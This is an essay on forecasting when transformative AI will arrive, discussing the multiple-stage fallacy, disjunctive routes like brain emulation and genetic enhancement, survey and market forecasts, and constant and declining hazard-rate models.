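People can make almost any event look improbable, even one that later happens, by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%, and he won the nomination.

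Multiplication is not at fault. For any three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and this is exact whether or not the steps are correlated. The trouble lies in estimating the conditional probabilities. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance overall. If they are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. If success at A raises the chance of B to 90%, both succeed 45% of the time. A forecaster who imagines that A has happened must therefore also imagine what else would be true in that world. Arbital suggests that people do this badly. Silver knew perfectly well that he needed conditional probabilities, but someone who merely imagines Trump winning four stages learns less from it than someone who watches him do it.

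People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so each extra step lowers the final estimate. Ten steps at 58% each would give about the same product as the ten figures from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. For the product to reach 50%, the steps would have to average 93%. A figure that high sounds overconfident for any one step, but the markets' 75% for Trump required roughly 80% and 90% for his last two stages.

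With AI, there is a strong reason to expect success at one step to make success at others more likely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a forum comment that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI. An AI that could do research might help design better robots, cheaper chips and faster ways of learning. If so, developing the algorithms should make several later steps much more likely.

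Steps can also be optional. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, a commenter called the argument unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it required too many things to succeed. The commenter compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers, each from a bell curve, is above average by requiring every number to be above its own average. That method gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, instead of the correct 50%, because it ignores cases where a high number makes up for a low one. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

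The commenter later withdrew part of this, acknowledging that the paper's estimate of running costs does allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain. The comparison still applies to the other steps. For instance, training might be slow, but less of it would be needed if skills learned in one task carried over to the next.

### The defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge that their ten-step framework was a trick that would give a tiny probability whatever the question. They replied that the same method gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. This is a good answer to that charge, but it doesn't show that their figures for 2043 are high enough.

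In the forum discussion, they responded to the criticism about correlation by saying that they had used conditional probabilities throughout, and that some steps would have had far lower probabilities if they hadn't assumed progress towards AGI. They also thought the critics were the overconfident ones, because their own low total probability came from being unsure about each step.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagreed with the commenter most clearly about learning. The commenter argued that running 10,000 copies of a system in parallel should cut its training time at least tenfold. They agreed that this works for a game such as Go, where a computer can simulate every move and calculate who has won. Driving is harder because simulations are imperfect and crashes are an expensive way to get feedback, so companies have to send out fleets of cars with human supervisors. An AI that learns from the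 consequences of its earlier actions also has to take some actions in sequence. And if researchers found the right algorithms only in 2038, the AI would have about five years left to learn nearly every human job.

They also replied to the argument about automated research. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they considered an early AGI that took between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations to train. That AGI couldn't help build the chips and power stations needed for its own training. Only its predecessors could, such as narrower AI or an AGI too expensive for wide use, and based on experience with those, they saw no reason to expect an enormous jump in construction.

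The logic is right, but a lot depends on where in that range the true figure lies. Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. If the largest runs then grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach the low figure in about 2033 and the high one only after 2043. If the low figure is right, AGI would have a decade in which it could help with the remaining steps. Systems that fall short of AGI are also much better at research than in 2023, when one of the pair said GPT-4 sped up his own programming.

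Whether a step is optional depends on how transformative AI is defined. If it must do nearly all valuable tasks, it needs capable robots. But AI that only did science could meet Karnofsky's broader definition. Under that definition, the robot step is optional and the limit of $25 an hour is too strict, because a machine that made important discoveries would be worth far more than that. We can therefore infer little from the 0.4% figure about the chance of transformative AI in this broader sense, even if we accept all ten estimates.

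### The opposite mistake

Long lists of routes can mislead too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the same forum, points out that someone who slightly overestimates the chance of each of many routes to an outcome will greatly overestimate the chance of the outcome itself. If ten independent routes each have a true chance of 2%, the chance that at least one works is 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, which still sounds modest, would put that chance at 65%.

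According to the post, people rarely do this calculation explicitly. They more often call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and imply that it is therefore likely. Bostrom's claim can be misused in this way. His list of five routes includes brain-computer interfaces and better organizations, and neither has come close to producing the required increase in capability. A forecaster could also lengthen the list by dividing AI into language models, world models, brain-inspired designs and simulated evolution, but a chip shortage or a ban would hold back all four.

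A forecast should account for both steps and routes. Each route needs its own chain of conditional steps, and the chance that each additional route succeeds should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Most of the numbers will still be guesses, but the forecaster will at least have to describe what the world looks like after AI has failed.

### When extra routes add much

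This table shows how many percentage points the extra routes add, using (1 − p₁) × r. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance that AI succeeds | r = 5% | r = 19% | r = 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 22.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 15.2 | 35.2 |

The extra routes matter most to someone whose doubts are specific to AI. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance this century because they think researchers lack an essential idea could reasonably choose a high value of r, and emulation and genetic enhancement might then more than double the total probability. Someone whose doubts are about war and collapse should choose a value near zero, as should anyone who expects a lasting ban on every way of creating greater intelligence.

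Anyone confident that the AI route will succeed can almost ignore the other routes. If they think success is 95% likely, even the generous value of r adds only about 2 percentage points, which is much less than the uncertainty in the 95%.

The other routes also need time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure of 41% by 2100 leaves a 59% chance of failure, so with r at 19% the other routes would add about 11 points. They would add almost nothing by 2043, although the chance of failure is far higher, because human brain emulation is probably decades away and a genetically enhanced child born in 2030 would be 13 in 2043.

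## How the alternative routes change forecast dates

Human brain emulations and genetically enhanced scientists are probably decades away, so they can change a forecast only in futures where transformative AI has not arrived first. They would bring the transformation forward in futures where AI would otherwise have come later, and add to the total chance of a transformation in futures where AI would never have come. The size of both effects depends on how likely a forecaster thinks it is that transformative AI will not arrive before the second half of this century.

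### The two effects on one forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If it arrives by then, the experts' median forecasts are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

To separate the two effects, we can assume, unrealistically, that another route is certain to deliver comparable capability in a known year. In the table, we treat AGI as transformative and spread its probability evenly within each part.

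| Year the other route delivers | AGI would have come later, but before 2100 | Average time saved in those futures | AGI would have come after 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 40% | 20 years | 20% |
| 2060 | 27% | 17 to 18 years | 20% |
| 2070 | 17% | 15 years | 20% |
| 2080 | 11% | 10 years | 20% |

If the route has only a one-in-four chance of working, the percentages fall to a quarter of their previous values. A route that would be ready in 2070 then raises the chance of a transformation by 2100 from 80% to 85%. There is another 4% chance that the route makes the transformation happen sooner, by 15 years on average.

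This does not move the median date, because the panel's figures reach 50% in about 2057, 13 years before the route could succeed. It does move the year in which the chance reaches 80%, from 2100 to about 2088. To shift the median, a route needs some chance of success before 2057. For example, if emulation had a 10% chance of working by the early 2050s in futures without AGI, the median would move to about 2053. A forecaster who reports only a median date can therefore leave out nearly all of the other routes' effect.

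### What the panel's medians hide

Combining a panel's medians gives only an illustrative result, partly because the experts disagree so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

That disagreement matters because the gain from other routes grows in proportion to the chance that AI fails, and using the experts' median for that chance would understate the gain. For example, if three experts put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, their median chance of failure is 20%, but their average is 28%, and most of that average comes from the sceptic.

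The institute's question is also indirect, because whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists is not quite the same as whether it will exist. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter credited the critic titotal with explaining an error in how the institute had presented the answers to an earlier question about what panelists would say. The commenter also thanked the institute for revising its report.

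The panel's forecasts may also be too late. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven major mathematical problems selected in 2000. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed the main technical checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, though the institute that awards the prizes had not yet recognized it. In spring 2026 the median expert also expected METR's longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If the panel's AGI forecasts are also too late, more of the probability belongs before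 2050 and the other routes matter less. But computers can check mathematical proofs and METR's software tasks, so earlier success than forecast in those areas is weaker evidence about other work.

### Much earlier forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both dates were more than a year earlier than the ones they had given three months before.

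The group has since added a method that can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies about twice as fast, and that the automated coder will arrive when it makes them about 20 times as fast. He tracks the speed-up minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That is about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months at his estimate of five months each. Counting from mid-2026, the automated coder would arrive in the first half of 2028. Extrapolations from company revenue and from METR's time horizon give similar dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

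A third member of the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group now assumes in its forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts exclude delays from bans and pauses. An automated coder would not yet be transformative AI, but the group expects much more capable systems to follow. The other routes would hardly change forecasts with dates this early; a child born in 2028 with the best imaginable genes, for example, would be six in January 2035.

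In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts overrate today's systems. He uses data released by OpenAI and Google on AI's work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, AI managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long.

A forty-fold gap need not mean a long delay, because closing it takes a little over five doublings, or under two years if the length doubles every four months. The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap, and Naam finds that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the early dates will be badly wrong, but the finding covers only a few months at one company.

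Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't settle the dispute either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think the tests are a poor measure of progress towards it.

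### Metaculus and AI Impacts

Forecasters on the website Metaculus also expect early dates. In late October 2026, their median forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030. They gave it a 25% chance by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, the median was September 2027.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting-site copy of the harder question, lists some of its criteria. Among other things, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as an AI. A system could pass this test without changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

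Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posed the original question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In October 2025 the median answer was June 2033, with a 75% chance by June 2045. Over the following year the median moved about two and a half years earlier, and the 75% date moved almost nine years earlier. The change in the 75% date matters more for the other routes because it lowers the probability that general AI arrives late enough for one of them to come first.

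| Forecast | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | General AI, including a two-hour Turing test | November 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2024 round | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
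| Panel's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel's experts, 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2024 round | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |

The choice of milestone matters a great deal in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Enhanced scientists who began work in 2060 would start 18 years after the median date for tasks but 38 years before the median date for occupations. The earlier date is the better guide to transformative AI, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could surely transform the world. The wording of the questions adds uncertainty. Some respondents give the year in which the chance reaches a given percentage, while others give the chance by a given year, and the second kind of question tends to produce later dates.

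### A constant yearly chance

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* works out what a slow route is worth if AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. With a hazard rate of h, the chance that AGI has not arrived after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The chance that it first arrives between years 40 and 50 is therefore

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰.

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it first arrives between years 40 and 50 is 0.129 − 0.077, or about 5%. At 10% a year, it is about 1%. He uses the result to value faster work on genetic enhancement. If enhanced people could prevent the catastrophe he expects from AGI, having them ready in year 40 instead of year 50 would save the world in exactly the futures where AGI arrives between those years. For forecasters, the same number is the probability that this ten-year head start would put the slow route ahead of AI.

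| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI by year 40 | AGI first arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 45% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 13% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The last column never rises much above 8% at any constant rate, because AGI has usually arrived before year 40 at high rates and usually hasn't arrived by year 50 at low ones. For anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely, the ten-year head start therefore matters less than whether the slow route works at all.

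### A yearly chance that falls

A constant annual chance of AGI is a poor assumption if the inputs to AI research stop growing so fast. Spending on computing can't keep multiplying for long, and a forecaster might think AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year of rapid growth than in any of the slower years that follow. The next table uses invented rates, starting at 10% a year in 2027, to compare three possibilities after 2030.

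| Chance of AGI each year | 2027–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 34% | 58% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% to 2030, then 2% | 34% | 22% | 28% | 16% |
| 10% to 2030, then a tenth lower each year | 34% | 37% | 3% | 26% |

If the rate drops to 2% and stays there, the chance that AGI arrives in the second half of the century is 28% instead of 8%. The chance that it arrives in Benson-Tilsen's window, years 40 to 50, rises from 1% to about 6%. AGI still arrives eventually in this version, so the other routes mainly bring the date forward.

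The last row shows a different kind of slowdown, in which each year's chance of AGI is a tenth lower than the previous year's. The chance soon becomes so small that if AGI hasn't come by 2050, it probably never will. Another route would therefore have few late arrivals to bring forward, but it could raise the total chance of AGI by producing it in some of the 26% of futures that otherwise don't have it this century. Both slowdowns start from the same 10% yearly chance, and someone watching AI in 2030 could not tell which one would follow.

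### How the routes change one another's dates

The analysis so far treats each route's timetable as independent, but progress on one route could speed up another. Enhanced researchers might have their largest effect by working on AI. The panel's figures imply about a 27% chance that AGI arrives between 2060 and 2100, and in those cases it arrives on average 17 or 18 years after 2060. If enhanced researchers started work in 2060 and doubled the speed of the remaining research, they would bring AGI forward by about nine years on average in those cases. AGI otherwise due in 2120 would arrive in 2090. Enhanced researchers could also delay AI if they used their abilities to enforce a ban.

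Brain science could also speed up AI, though the effect currently looks tiny. In one rough estimate, neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress, since most of the advances behind language models came from mathematics and engineering. An extra $100 million for brain emulation would equal about 7% of the world's annual spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.2% of a year, so the extra money would bring advanced AI forward by a little under a day. Less and more generous assumptions give a range from about five hours to four days.

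That estimate assumes steady progress, but a single discovery about how brains learn might save AI researchers years. If such a discovery had a 20% chance in any decade and saved five years, neuroscience would contribute about 10% of progress, and the gain from $100 million would still be under three days. These figures would be far too low if AI had stalled for lack of an idea that brains already use, because neuroscience might then be the quickest way to find it.

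AI probably influences the other routes more than they influence it. AI already traces neurons in brain images, and better systems could help geneticists find which variants affect intelligence. But Inc. Russia points out that AI cannot shorten the real experiments that biology requires, and it can't make a child grow up faster. Metaculus forecasters doubt that emulation will come soon, even with AI's help. They give human mind uploading a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI and a 4.5% chance of happening by five years after it. Fewer than a hundred people answered each question, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

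The other routes benefit most if AI becomes good enough to speed up biology but stalls before it becomes transformative. Emulation and enhancement would then arrive sooner than their current schedules suggest, and before AGI. Help from an AI that is already transforming the world would come too late for them to arrive first.

### Whether long-run models count other routes

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy is probably the best-known long-run model of AI. She used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave most weight to amounts in between, which she calculated from the size a neural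 network might need and the length of the tasks it would have to learn.

She then projected when falling chip prices, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make each amount affordable. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Karnofsky summarized the 2020 results as more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Cotra's biological anchors model uses brains and evolution only to estimate how much computation AI needs. It doesn't include the biological routes, so its dates would stay the same if emulation and genetic enhancement were both impossible. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament that included 80 superforecasters. The comparison covered inputs such as the price of computing and the most that developers would spend on training, but not progress on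 the other routes.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach is similar, but it replaces the biological yardsticks with scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training computation and its performance. The approach's default settings give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Those settings extrapolate past trends and don't represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff.

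A forecaster who relies on either model has to add the other routes separately, using their chance of success if AI fails. Adding emulation doesn't double count it here, though it can with surveys whose definitions of AI include emulation. The forecaster could also include enhanced researchers in Cotra's model by raising the rate at which algorithms improve. Raising that rate after 2060 would shift only the late dates, since she expected the needed computation to become affordable before then in most cases.

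### If AI has stalled by 2040

If AGI had not arrived by about 2040, anyone who held the panel's forecast would need to revise it only modestly, because it gave AGI just a 20% chance by 2039. Of the remaining 80 percentage points, 60 fall before 2100, so the chance of AGI before 2100 would drop from 80% to 75%. The median date would move from about 2057 to about 2065. Someone who held the Metaculus forecast would be more surprised, because it gave a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036.

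A forecaster who was unsure which view to believe should shift towards the slower one. Imagine that in 2026 she thought two rates equally likely, 10% a year and 1% a year. The chance of getting through the 14 years from 2027 to 2040 without AGI is 23% at the faster rate and 87% at the slower one. By Bayes' rule, the slower rate now deserves

0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.23) ≈ 79%

of her confidence instead of 50%. Her chance of AGI by 2100 falls from about 76% to 57%, so the futures in which other routes can add to the total grow from 24% to 43%.

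This calculation uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived. If AI had also stopped improving, she should lower her forecast further and ask whether whatever stopped it would also hold back the other routes.

By 2040 she would also have 14 more years of evidence about the other routes, including whether anyone had emulated a mouse that could learn and whether doctors could safely grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells. If those efforts had failed, she might give the other routes a 10% chance of succeeding by 2100 without AGI, which would add about 4 percentage points to her total. If they had succeeded, she might give them 40%, which would add about 17.

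The AI stall would not speed up the other routes, except perhaps by freeing money and talent. A strong genetic method that first worked in 2046 would still not produce working scientists until about 2067. Benson-Tilsen expects people who ignored genetic research in the 2020s to regret it once AI turns out to be slower than they thought. By 2040, when enhanced scientists could start work would depend largely on how much research people had done before anyone knew that AI would stall.
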